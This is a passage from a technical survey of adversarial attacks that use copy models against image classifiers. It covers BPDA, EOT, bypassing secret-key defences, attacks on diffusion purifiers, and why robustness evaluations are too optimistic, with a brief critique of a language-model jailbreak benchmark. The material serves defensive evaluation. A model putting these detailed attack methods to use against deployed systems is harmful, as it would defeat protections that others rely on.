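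They also trained copies in many other ways. Some smooth the copy directly by penalising the size of its gradients with respect to the pixels. Another, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct label a probability below 1. The table gives results for ResNet18 copies against an ordinary VGG16. Where it shows a range, the ends come from the weakest and strongest of the five versions they trained of that method.

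| Training of the copy | Average cosine with the target | Success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 71.4% |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 15.7–37.6% |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 44.8–46.8% |
| Penalty on the gradient of the loss | 0.139 | 93.2% |
| Penalty on the gradients of the outputs | 0.185 | 91.3% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.196 | 94.1% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation with the penalty on output gradients | 0.219 | 96.6% |

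Penalising the gradient of the loss improved the attack by 22 points without changing the cosine, so smoothness matters in its own right. Label smoothing also made the copy smoother, but it reduced alignment so much that the attack got worse.

Across all these copies, accuracy was only weakly correlated with attack success, at between −0.26 and 0.29 depending on the data set, target and budget. The correlation was 0.41 to 0.77 for smoothness and 0.59 to 0.92 for the cosine. Strong versions of techniques like CutMix made copies generalise best to new images but gave the worst attacks. However, Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the copies reasonably accurate, with the ones they had smoothed all above 90%, so accuracy varied too little to explain much. A very inaccurate copy would presumably produce weak attacks.

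How much each of the two properties matters also depends on the budget. Against VGG16, the correlation with the cosine fell from 0.92 at 4/255 to 0.82 at 16/255, while the correlation with smoothness rose from 0.61 to 0.77. This makes sense, because over a longer distance the attacker depends more on the gradient staying the same.

### Copying the target's training method

If alignment matters, an attacker might expect to do best by training the copy exactly as the developer trained the target. Zhang and colleagues also tested this, with ResNet18 copies and VGG16 targets trained in several ways.

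| Training of the target | Success with an ordinary copy | Success with a copy trained like the target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, budget 0.01 | 51.3% | 77.0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.05 | 22.5% | 69.6% |
| CutMix | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| Label smoothing | 72.3% | 46.7% |
| Mixup (blending whole images and their labels) | 69.3% | 54.4% |

Training the copy in the same way as the target made the attack much stronger when the target had a defence, but weakened it in the other three cases. Mixup is the oddest of the three, because using it on the copy as well as the target raised their cosine similarity from 0.038 to 0.160 and still weakened the attack. This may be because Mixup tends to make CIFAR-10 networks less smooth.

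An attacker who knows the developer's whole training recipe may therefore make the best copy by keeping the adversarial training but dropping other techniques that improve accuracy.

### Stopping the training early

An attacker can get a better copy with much less computation by stopping its training early. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved a copy of their network after every epoch (one pass through the training data). Their networks reached their best validation loss after 80 to 89 epochs. In their first test, which used one ResNet18 to attack another, the most effective copies came from epochs 20 to 40.

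Adversarial examples made on an undertrained copy lowered the target's accuracy much more than those made on a fully trained copy. The tests used undefended CIFAR-10 targets, a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), and a version of repeated FGSM that carries some momentum over from earlier steps. Examples made on a fully trained ResNet18 copy cut the accuracy of a separately trained ResNet18 to 15.63%, and those made on an undertrained copy cut it to 2.23%. Against GoogLeNet, a different architecture, they cut accuracy to 26.64% and 5.62% respectively. Undertraining the copy also helped more than improving the attack. With the fully trained copy, a more elaborate method that adjusts the network's internal features cut the ResNet18 target's accuracy only to about 10%, whereas plain repeated FGSM on an undertrained copy cut it to 2.20%.

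By definition, these copies were worse at the original task than the finished ones. Miller and Vosoughi think attacks made on them work better on the real model because the copies' loss is less curved and has fewer local peaks, which agrees with the later results on smoothness.

They picked the best epoch after seeing the results, which a real attacker can't do. But for all but one attack, the same epoch worked best against every target, so an attacker could find it by testing on other models of their own. On ImageNet the gains were smaller, and with MobileNetV2 as the copy they mostly disappeared. DenseNet121 kept 31.50% accuracy against attacks made on an undertrained MobileNetV2 and 29.59% against attacks made on a fully trained one.

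### How much is luck

Two copies trained the same way can give different results. Zhang and colleagues averaged their success rates over three random starts, and the error bars were 3.5 points for the ordinary copy against VGG16 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the error bars for copies trained with the penalty on the gradient of the loss reached 14.3 points around an average of 62.5%. A tester who trains only one copy could easily misjudge the target by that much.

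To study the role of chance in the target, Katzir and Elovici trained one copy on handwritten digits, then 100 targets that differed from it only in their random starting weights. They used the copy to make 100 different adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test images, and recorded the share of targets that each example fooled. In the terms used earlier, they drew 100 targets from $P_K$ for an attacker who knows the whole recipe.

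How many targets an example fooled depended mostly on the image it was made from. The share of targets fooled had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all 100,000 examples, but an average of only 0.02 among the 100 examples made from the same image. An attacker could therefore gain a lot by choosing another image, but very little by altering the same image in another way. An attacker who is free to choose the image can test candidates on several of their own models and submit the one that fools the most models.

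An attacker who can submit only one image has a harder problem, because even if the image fools 60 targets out of 100, the attacker can't tell whether the real target is one of the 60. Katzir and Elovici conclude that predicting the outcome for a particular target is practically impossible without its weights.

Their method probably exaggerates the role of luck, because it produces examples just past the copy's boundary. A slight shift in the target's boundary can put them back on the correct side. Demontis and colleagues recommend using the whole budget to make the copy as confident as possible in its mistake, because such examples transfer better. PGD with a full budget does this, so its results should depend less on the random start.

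### Defended and undefended copies

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) is the largest comparison of copies. It covers nine attacks and 181 public models, with 18 used as copies and the other 163 as targets. The targets are 12 undefended and 66 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, and 68 undefended and 17 defended ImageNet classifiers. The attack budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

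For each attack they compared undefended copies with three defended ones, which had the lowest, median and highest robust accuracy when attacked directly with AutoAttack. The defended CIFAR-10 targets got 12.28% of unaltered images wrong on average. The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to that error rate.

| Attack | Undefended copies | Least robust defended copy | Median defended copy | Most robust defended copy |
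|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admix | 4.25 | 11.72 | 15.56 | 15.51 |
| AutoAttack | 1.59 | 6.89 | 12.77 | 11.64 |
| BIA | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| CDTP | 1.03 | 2.92 | 1.65 | 2.43 |
| LGV | 3.06 | 9.28 | 6.37 | 3.80 |
| OPS | 4.61 | 9.12 | 10.12 | 10.64 |
| PGN | 3.74 | 10.61 | 16.02 | 13.55 |
| SSAH | 0.14 | 2.30 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| VNI-FGSM | 3.40 | 10.33 | 17.19 | 15.56 |
| Average | 2.54 | 7.15 | 9.00 | 8.27 |

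The best attack added 17.19 points with a defended copy, compared with 4.61 with undefended copies. All nine attacks did better with the least robust defended copy than with undefended ones. On ImageNet, the best results were 8.15 points with a defended copy and 3.67 with undefended ones. Most published tests of copy attacks have used only undefended copies, and Fenaux and colleagues conclude that these tests badly underestimated the danger to defended models.

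In an earlier survey, the BIA attack succeeded over 93% of the time against undefended ImageNet networks, but here it added at most 1.18 points. A high success rate against undefended targets does not predict how well an attack will do against defended ones.

Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether a more robust copy gives a stronger attack. They ranked the remaining 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robust accuracy, picked one at random from each tenth of the list, and used these ten as copies against every other defended model. For each attack, the correlation between the copy's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5, so they conclude that the copy's robustness isn't a significant factor. With only ten copies, a correlation of 0.5 can easily arise by chance, but a real effect of moderate size could also go unnoticed. In the table, the least robust copy did clearly worse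 than the median one with three of the four strongest attacks, and one point worse with the other, OPS. Whether the copy has a defence at all affects the attack's success much more than how robust that defence makes it.

The targets still classified about 70.5% of the images correctly under the strongest of these attacks. The strongest RobustBench model in *Auto-ART* had about the same accuracy under direct attack, and most defended models have much lower accuracy. Therefore, even attacks made on a defended copy probably fail to find many of the target's adversarial examples.

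### A conflict over undefended targets

Awad and colleagues found that attacks made on defended copies work better against defended targets, and this advantage was unusually consistent across pairs of models. Attacks made on defended copies brought every defended target below 28% accuracy, whichever of the four architectures the copy had, while those made on undefended copies brought none below 38%. The copy's architecture had a smaller effect. A defended DenseNet201 kept 6.85% accuracy when the copy was a smaller defended DenseNet and 25.05% when it was a small defended vision transformer, which has a very different design.

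The two studies' results conflict for undefended targets. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points, using the median defended copy and the average of all nine attacks for Fenaux and colleagues.

| Study | Undefended target, undefended copy | Undefended target, defended copy | Defended target, undefended copy | Defended target, defended copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | 71.4 | 20.9 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
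| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet at 4/255 | 33.2 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet at 16/255 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 16.2 | 51.2 |

According to Fenaux and colleagues, an attacker does best using a defended copy against a defended target and an undefended copy against an undefended one. Awad and colleagues instead found that defended copies work better against both kinds of target.

The training and attack budgets probably explain this. Awad and colleagues trained their defended models with a budget of 2/255 and attacked at 16/255. Their copies were therefore only slightly robust, which is the kind that Zhang and colleagues found to work best against ordinary targets, and smooth copies work better when the attack budget is large. Fenaux and colleagues took their copies from a leaderboard for robustness at 4/255 and 8/255, so the developers had probably trained them with larger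 budgets, and the attacks made on them used a smaller budget. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageNette, the benefit of replacing an ordinary copy with an adversarially trained one depended heavily on the attack budget. Success against an ordinary VGG16 rose from 11.2% to only 14.7% at 4/255, but from 61.7% to 96.5% at 16/255.

LGV, one of the attacks in the larger study, also fits this explanation. Before attacking, it trains the copy further at a high learning rate, without adversarial examples. With the median defended copy, LGV added 85.91 points of error on undefended CIFAR-10 targets, while none of the other eight attacks added more than 24. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training wears away the copy's defence.

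Awad and colleagues propose a different reason why attacks made on defended copies transfer well. They mapped which pixels influenced the networks' answers. In a picture of an ostrich, the defended network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. If all defended networks learn to recognise the same body parts, an alteration that disrupts those parts should fool many of them. A few example images are weak evidence for this, but Zhang and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks align well with those of other networks trained to be smooth with respect to their inputs.

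## How is a defence approximated when it is secret, random or has no usable gradient?

In most of the attacks described so far, the copy was a complete second model. An attacker who already has most of the target needs to copy only the part that obstructs the attack. That part may be a calculation with no useful gradient, a random choice, a step that depends on a secret key, or training that the developer does after the attacker has submitted the altered images.

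Defences like these often cause gradient masking, which hides adversarial examples without removing them. Athalye and colleagues speak of obfuscated gradients when the design of the defence makes gradient masking inevitable. They describe three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds its input.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence makes random choices.
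- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of calculation. If each of 50 steps halves the gradient, less than a million-billionth of it reaches the image.

### Steps without a useful gradient

Software calculates a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through the model to produce the output. The backward pass works from the output back to the input, multiplying the slopes of all the steps. If any step has a slope of zero, the gradient is zero.

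Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is the method used earlier to get around pixel rounding. The attacker runs the real model in the forward pass, then replaces the step that has no usable gradient with a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

Take a model with a single input $x$ and the score $2 \cdot \mathrm{round}(x) - 1$, which answers "yes" if the score is positive. At $x = 0.4$ the rounded value is 0, so the score is −1 and the answer is "no". Moving $x$ to 0.41 or 0.45 changes nothing, so the true gradient is zero and PGD stays where it is. With BPDA, the attacker does this:

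1. Run the real model forward, which gives −1.
2. In the backward pass, treat rounding as the identity function, whose slope is 1. The gradient is then $2 \times 1 = 2$.
3. The gradient is positive, so raise $x$ by a step of 0.2, to 0.6.
4. Run the real model again. The rounded value is now 1, the score is +1, and the answer has flipped to "yes".

With a step of 0.05, the score would stay at −1 after the first round. But the approximate gradient would still be 2, so the attacker would keep taking steps until $x$ passed 0.5.

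The identity function is a good stand-in for many defences because they clean up an image before classifying it and are supposed to return something close to the original. If $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ the classifier, the approximation at an image $\hat x$ is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g(\hat x)}$$

The attacker cleans the image, calculates the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies it to the original.

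If the step changes the image more drastically, the attacker has to design a closer match. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. To attack this defence, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a gradual ramp. The developers' own attack had left the defended network with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and BPDA left it with 0%. The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, which prepared the network only for their weaker attack, and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

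An attacker could also use the smooth function in both passes, which would make the whole model an ordinary copy. Athalye and colleagues found this many times less effective than BPDA against one defence and completely ineffective against another. The exact forward pass matters because the slopes of the later layers depend on their inputs, which in the example above are 0 rather than 0.4. BPDA's gradients are still slightly wrong, so it often needs more rounds than an attack with exact gradients.

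### Fresh randomness

Some defences randomly resize the image or switch off random neurons each time the model classifies an image. An attacker can use the gradient for one random choice to fool the model under that choice, but the model will make a different choice when it classifies the submitted image.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) aims at the average over all the choices instead. If $t$ is a random transformation drawn from a distribution $T$, and $f$ is the quantity that the attacker wants to change, then

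$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Suppose the slope at one pixel is +3 for half of the random choices and −1 for the other half. The average is +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel's value. An attacker who uses a single sample would move it the wrong way half the time, but averaging ten samples reduces this to about 5% of the time.

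Averaging over $k$ samples takes $k$ gradients for every step of PGD. An attack with 100 steps and 20 samples per step calculates 2,000 gradients per image. Halving the random error in each average takes four times as many samples.

Athalye and colleagues found that ten samples were enough to attack a defence that switches off random neurons, and reduced its accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031. Another defence resizes the image to between 299 and 330 pixels at random and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 combinations. The attacker can sample these combinations instead of trying them all, although its developers thought an attack over a large number of them would be "computationally impossible". EOT cut the accuracy from the 32.8% reported by the defence's developers to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong ten times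 out of ten.

### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues developed these methods to test nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed, without mathematical proof, that their defences were robust against an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each paper had set for the attacker. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

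The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a digit with the closest image that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generative network's own images. A perfect search for the closest image would return these unchanged, so in theory the defence has an accuracy of 0%. The real search is imprecise and often spoiled the attack, which accounts for some of the defence's apparent robustness. They therefore switched to BPDA, which reduced the defence's accuracy to 55%.

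### Secret keys

A developer can also draw the random numbers once and keep them secret. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*, proposed shuffling the pixels with a secret key:

1. Divide the image into blocks of, say, 4 by 4 pixels. With three colours, each block contains 48 numbers.
2. Use the key to choose one order for the numbers in a block.
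3. Rearrange every block of every image in that order.
4. Train the network on shuffled images, and shuffle every incoming image in the same way before classifying it.

A block of $n$ numbers has $n!$ possible orders, so there are about $2.1 \times 10^{13}$ keys for $n = 16$ and about $1.2 \times 10^{61}$ for $n = 48$, far too many to try. In this threat model, the attacker has everything, including the network's weights, except the key. Shuffling has a usable gradient for anyone who knows the order.

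AprilPyone and Kiya tested the defence with guessed keys. Their attacker shuffles the image with a guessed key, runs PGD on the shuffled image, then undoes the shuffling and submits the result. Shuffling moves the changes without making them larger, so the altered image stays within the budget. With a budget of 8/255, the network kept 89.66% accuracy, compared with 91.55% on unaltered images. An adversarially trained network had 46% accuracy under attack.

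That result is less impressive than it looks, because a wrong key gives the network scrambled images unlike its training images. Its gradient on them has little to do with how it classifies correctly shuffled ones.

The number of keys limits only an attacker who has to find the right one, and an attacker can fool the target without finding it. If an alteration made under some other key fools the target with probability $p$, the attacker succeeds after $1/p$ images on average, regardless of the number of keys.

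In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020), the attacker trains a copy of the model with their own key. Attacks made on this copy succeeded 5.07% of the time against the shuffling defence. Even at this low rate, an attacker who can submit 20 different images would expect about one success.

The longer paper also shows that the number of possible keys is a poor guide to how hard it is to find a usable one. One variant of the defence, called Bit Flipping, inverts the brightness of half the numbers in each block, and the key determines which half. With 48 numbers per block, there are about $3.2 \times 10^{13}$ keys. The attacker starts with a random key, swaps two of its entries, and keeps the swap if the network's accuracy on a batch of images improves. Ten rounds through all the pairs take at most 11,280 swaps. Attacks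 using the resulting key succeeded 77.76% of the time, presumably because a nearly correct key gives a nearly correct image, so the attacker can approach the right key gradually. Another variant has the same number of keys but encrypts the chosen half instead of inverting it. With the same search, attacks succeeded only 3.27% of the time against that variant and 3.70% against shuffling.

### Bypassing the key

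Shuffling fell two years later to an attack that doesn't look for the key at all. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, call it Parametric Bypass Approximation. It uses the fact that the attacker has the classifier's weights and training data:

1. Put a new, untrained network where the secret step would be, in front of the real classifier.
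2. Freeze the classifier's weights.
3. Train the new network until the two together label the training images correctly.
4. Run PGD through both, and submit the altered images to the real target.

The attacker never has to run the secret step or see its output, because the new network only has to turn images into inputs the classifier can use. Rusu and colleagues trained a classifier with block-wise shuffling, and the bypass attack reduced its accuracy from 96.98% on unaltered images to 0.00% at 8/255. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the classifier had appeared 69% robust to the other attacks they tried, including some made on adversarially trained copies, but the bypass attack again reduced its accuracy to 0.00%.

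They also tested a keyed defence of their own, called LINAC. For each image, it trains a small network to predict the colour of a pixel from its position, starting from secret random weights. The classifier then receives the small network's internal activations in place of the pixels. Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 wrong keys, and the best gave 57% accuracy, compared with 93% for the right one. They then made attacks on many copies, at a budget of 8/255:

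| What the attacker uses | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| An undefended copy | 81.91% |
| Ten copies with LINAC, each under the attacker's own key | 75.64% |
| A copy adversarially trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget | 54.97% |
| Ten copies with a simplified LINAC, attacked with BPDA | 51.17% |
| A copy adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget | 39.20% |
| All 23 copies together | 37.04% |
| Parametric Bypass Approximation | 35.32% |

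Against LINAC, a single copy with a completely different defence was much more useful to the attacker than ten copies with LINAC itself. Among adversarially trained models, by contrast, copying the defence helps. LINAC's boundaries between classes seem to change with the key and to be less smooth than those of ordinary networks, which would make the LINAC copies hard to attack and unlike the target.

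Each row counts an image as fooled if any of four attack methods worked, so these figures apply to an attacker who can submit several versions of each image, or dozens when using all 23 copies. PGD through the bypass network alone left accuracy at 44.05%. LINAC held up better than shuffling, but Rusu and colleagues don't claim that it is robust. The classifier behind it is not robust, since it had 0% accuracy under PGD when combined with the bypass network.

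The inventors of block-wise shuffling now accept that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass it. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) therefore also keep the network's first and last layers secret, so an attacker can't simply freeze the whole classifier and train a bypass in front of it. On ImageNet, their version with one key classified 71.98% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 64.74% against attacks made on the public network it was built from, and 70.65% against attacks made on a copy that the attacker had adjusted using a guessed key.

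Neither copy was adversarially trained, although adversarially trained copies had worked well against LINAC. Another version of the defence picks one of five keys at random for each image. Attacks on it succeeded 8.46% of the time when the attacker used one guessed key, and 14.77% of the time when the attacker averaged over five. The rate was still rising when the test stopped, and MaungMaung and colleagues ask for further testing against adaptive attacks.

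### Models that retrain on the test inputs

The defences above finish training before the attacker acts. In a transductive defence, the developer waits for a batch of images, updates the model on those images without their labels, and then classifies them. The attacker knows the procedure but has to submit the images before the updated model exists.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, write the attacker's task as a bilevel problem, which is one optimisation problem inside another:

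$$\max_{V' \in N(V)} L_a(F^*, V') \quad \text{subject to} \quad F^* \in \arg\min_F L_d(F, D, U')$$

$V$ is the original labelled batch, and $N(V)$ is the set of all versions of it within the budget. The attacker chooses $V'$ from this set to raise the loss $L_a$. The developer sees only the altered images, $U'$, and uses them with the training data $D$ to find the model $F^*$ with the lowest training loss $L_d$. Every change to the images also changes the model, so the attacker would have to differentiate through the entire training run to get an exact gradient. Chen and colleagues consider BPDA unsuitable for a computation this complicated.

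A simple approach, which Chen and colleagues call the Fixed Point Attack, is to attack the current model, run the developer's update on the altered images, attack the updated model, and repeat. The attack can cycle without converging. Suppose the attacker brightens the images, and the update makes the model resist brightening but leaves it vulnerable to darkening. The attacker switches to darkening, the update corrects for that, and brightening works again. At each stage, the altered images fool the previous model but not the one that will classify them.

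Their Greedy Model Space Attack keeps all the earlier models:

1. Attack the original model to get an altered batch.
2. Run the developer's update on that batch to get a new model, and add it to the collection.
3. Look for alterations that fool every model in the collection, by raising either their average loss or the lowest of their losses.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new batch.
5. Submit the batch that did the most damage to the model updated on it.

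The attack relies on transfer. An alteration that fools many of the models the update might produce will probably fool the next one too.

Chen and colleagues tested four of these defences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. RMC adjusts the model to each test image using similar training images. DENT adjusts a few of the network's parameters to make its predictions more confident. DANN trains a new network to find features that the training images and the test batch share. The fourth defence repeats adversarial training from scratch with new random numbers. The greedy column gives the lower result from the two ways of combining the losses.

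| Defence | Original model alone, AutoAttack | Defence, AutoAttack on original model | Defence, Fixed Point Attack | Defence, greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained network | 44.3% | 77.9% | 40.8% | 39.6% |
| DENT, adversarially trained network | 58.0% | 64.4% | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| DANN | 0.0% | 66.6% | 54.0% | 5.5% |
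| Repeated adversarial training | 45.3% | 72.1% | 58.6% | 54.1% |

The original model is a poor copy of most of these defences. Attacks made on it left RMC with 94.2% accuracy, but the Fixed Point Attack reduced that to 8.5%. Updating an adversarially trained network with RMC made it less robust than leaving it unchanged. The DENT paper reported robustness gains of more than 20 points, but Chen and colleagues found gains of less than 3.

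Keeping the earlier models clearly helped the attacker only against DANN. Against the other defences, the greedy attack was at most a few points better than the Fixed Point Attack.

Repeated adversarial training did help, by about 9 points, which surprised Chen and colleagues. The attacker trained ten models with the same procedure and looked for alterations that fooled them all, but the developer then trained an eleventh. The network of Mądry and colleagues had the same advantage against attacks made on a retrained copy, since there too the attacker knew everything except the random numbers. The defence requires a full run of adversarial training for each batch, and a better attack using copies might reduce the gain.

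### Diffusion-based purification

Purification tries to remove the attacker's alteration before the classifier sees the image. PixelDefend (2018) used a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They dismissed attacking the whole system because the gradients would vanish and the calculation would take too long. Athalye and colleagues avoided both problems with BPDA and reduced accuracy to 9%.

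Newer purifiers use diffusion models, the type of model behind many image generators. The purifier adds noise to the image to drown out the alteration, then removes the noise in many small steps, so the attacker must work through a long chain of calculations with fresh randomness. The best-known version, DiffPure, had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 in its original paper, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). The original test used AutoAttack, but with estimated gradients.

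The gradient had to be estimated because computing it exactly normally requires storing the intermediate results of every step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that a 2-gigabyte diffusion model needs up to 25 gigabytes of memory for only five denoising steps.

DiffPure's developers used the adjoint method, which treats the denoising as a continuous process and finds the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps, and in theory the gradient is exact. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) points out that in practice the gradient depends on how accurately a numerical solver handles the equation, which can be a problem. In 2023, Lee and Kim proposed taking the gradient from a surrogate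 for the real denoising process.

The attacker can also train a network to imitate the purifier and use it for BPDA. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attempt that took about 2,000 GPU-hours for a test on 100 images, largely because the training data had to come from running the purifier. A second attack targeted a weaker purifier with only nine denoising steps, where exact gradients were feasible. It succeeded after two days on two GPUs, or about 96 GPU-hours. The purifiers were different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but approximating a gradient can clearly take more compute than calculating it exactly.

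Exact gradients are becoming practical for longer purifiers too. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) uses checkpointing, in which the computer discards most intermediate results and recalculates them during the backward pass. This takes more computing time, but memory use stays constant however many steps the purifier has. The attack combines these gradients with PGD and EOT. The paper also notes that earlier studies with stronger attacks had already found diffusion-based defences substantially less robust than the original tests suggested. So the 70.64% for DiffPure partly reflects the attacker's poor gradients.

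Recent proposals for purifiers include stronger tests from the start. *NADD* (2026) keeps the purification short enough for exact gradients and averages over 20 random runs. To limit computation, it measures robust accuracy on only 512 images. At an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, so small differences between purifiers mean little. Randomness adds further uncertainty, because a purifier may misclassify an image in one run and get it right in the next, even without an attack.

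*PurSAMERE* (2026) proposes a purifier that always gives the same result for the same image, and tests it against an attacker who also knows the random seed, so the attack doesn't need EOT. The gradients still come from BPDA, and the paper relies on taking enough steps, up to 200, to make up for their inaccuracy. More steps can even out errors that vary from step to step, but they won't help if the approximation consistently points in the wrong direction.

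## Why do evaluations overstate robustness, and how does it show?

Worst-case risk covers every permitted alteration of every image, and copy risk covers every copy and attack that the attacker has the resources to use. A tester can try only a few of these possibilities. If those attempts fail on an image, the tester counts it as safe, even though an untried attack might have worked. Apart from chance variation in the choice of test images, measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high but not too low.

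Ordinary accuracy is easier to measure than robustness. A few hundred randomly chosen images give a fair estimate, and more images give a better one. But more images don't make up for a weak attack, which will fail on them for the same reasons it failed on the first set. Carlini and colleagues also point out that mistakes in a security test are hard to notice. A buggy attack produces the same result as a good defence, because the target keeps giving the right answers either way.

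### Weak copies and undefended copies

Even a careful test can greatly overstate robustness. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) trained ImageNet networks partly on alterations made on other, fixed networks. They then tested them with 20 attacks, using five methods on each of three new copies and on the three combined, and reported accuracy against the most successful attack. Their best network still classified 73.0% of images correctly when each pixel could change by up to 16 brightness levels. By 2020, a better way of attacking copies had cut its accuracy to 22%.

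All three copies were undefended, and the five attack methods weren't designed to transfer. Later methods carry momentum from step to step, transform the image at random during the attack, or rely more on the gradient that flows through a network's shortcut connections. Tramèr and colleagues' theoretical guarantee covered only future attacks that aren't "much stronger" on average than the ones used in training, and nobody in 2017 could tell how strong future attacks would be.

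DEEPSEC, a platform that Ling and others published in 2019 for comparing attacks and defences, also computed its attacks on an undefended model and replayed them on defended ones, although its developers described the tests as white-box. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, compares this to testing one cipher with an attack that exploits the weaknesses of another. The DEEPSEC paper concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective, but Carlini replies that most have 0% robustness against the best known attacks. The later comparison by Fenaux and colleagues supports his objection, because using a defended copy made the best attack nearly four times as damaging to defended CIFAR-10 targets.

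### Unadapted attacks and early stopping

Testing a model with an attack's published settings can overstate its robustness, and testing it with the same attack used in training is even more likely to do so. Tramèr and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier on images altered by a one-step attack with a random start. Its accuracy was over 90% under that attack but 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

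The problem persists in tests of language models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how often models give forbidden responses under attack. Its developers try attack settings on three stand-in models and keep those that succeed most often. Every system then gets the same test, which is reasonable for comparing products, but the attacks are not adapted to the system being tested.

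A tester can also stop the attack too soon. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 and steps of one brightness level, PGD usually converges within 100 or 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues cite a case that took a million steps. Attacks that use only the target's outputs sometimes need more than 100,000 queries. Few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a low step limit is hard to justify as part of the threat model. Building the copy also takes sustained work, as the daily retraining in the macaque experiment showed.

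### Averages over attacks

An attacker will use whichever attack works, so the average success of many attacks is a poor measure of security. DEEPSEC reported such averages, even across different threat models. Carlini explains that a reported robustness of 60% meant that the attacker fails 60% of the time after picking a distance measure at random ($\ell_\infty$ half the time, $\ell_2$ 45% of the time, and $\ell_0$, which counts changed pixels, 5% of the time) and then a random attack for that measure.

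A defence's average accuracy over many attacks can hide its weakness to some of them. A 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, scored each defence by its average accuracy over all the attacks competitors submitted. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the winner scored 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against the most effective attack. A lower-ranked defence kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack.

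*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* also appears to pool its attacks, since one of them contributes about an eleventh of a system's results. If the other attacks always failed, one that always worked would then add only about 9 percentage points to the rate of forbidden responses. A pooled rate describes attackers who choose their methods at random, so it doesn't show what one attacker can do after finding the method that works.

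Success rates can also mislead when they refer to different images. DEEPSEC tested each attack on an adversarially trained network using only the images that had already fooled the undefended model. There were 134 of these for a one-step attack and 1,000 for the repeated version of the same attack. The one-step attack had the higher success rate, 39% compared with 16.3%, but it fooled the defended network on only about 52 images, while the repeated attack fooled it on 163.

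### When the copy attack beats the direct attack

If a copy attack fools the target more often than the direct attack does, the direct attack must be missing adversarial examples.

The best-known case is a version of Inception v3, an ImageNet network, that Kurakin and others adversarially trained with a one-step variant of FGSM. This attack pushes the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The network resisted the attack well, and attacks with more steps didn't transfer to it reliably, so its developers concluded that it would also withstand attackers who lacked its weights. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by computing the one-step attack on several networks, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels. Without an attack, both targets in the table get 22.0% of images wrong.

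| Network the attack was computed on | Error of ordinary Inception v3 | Error of adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
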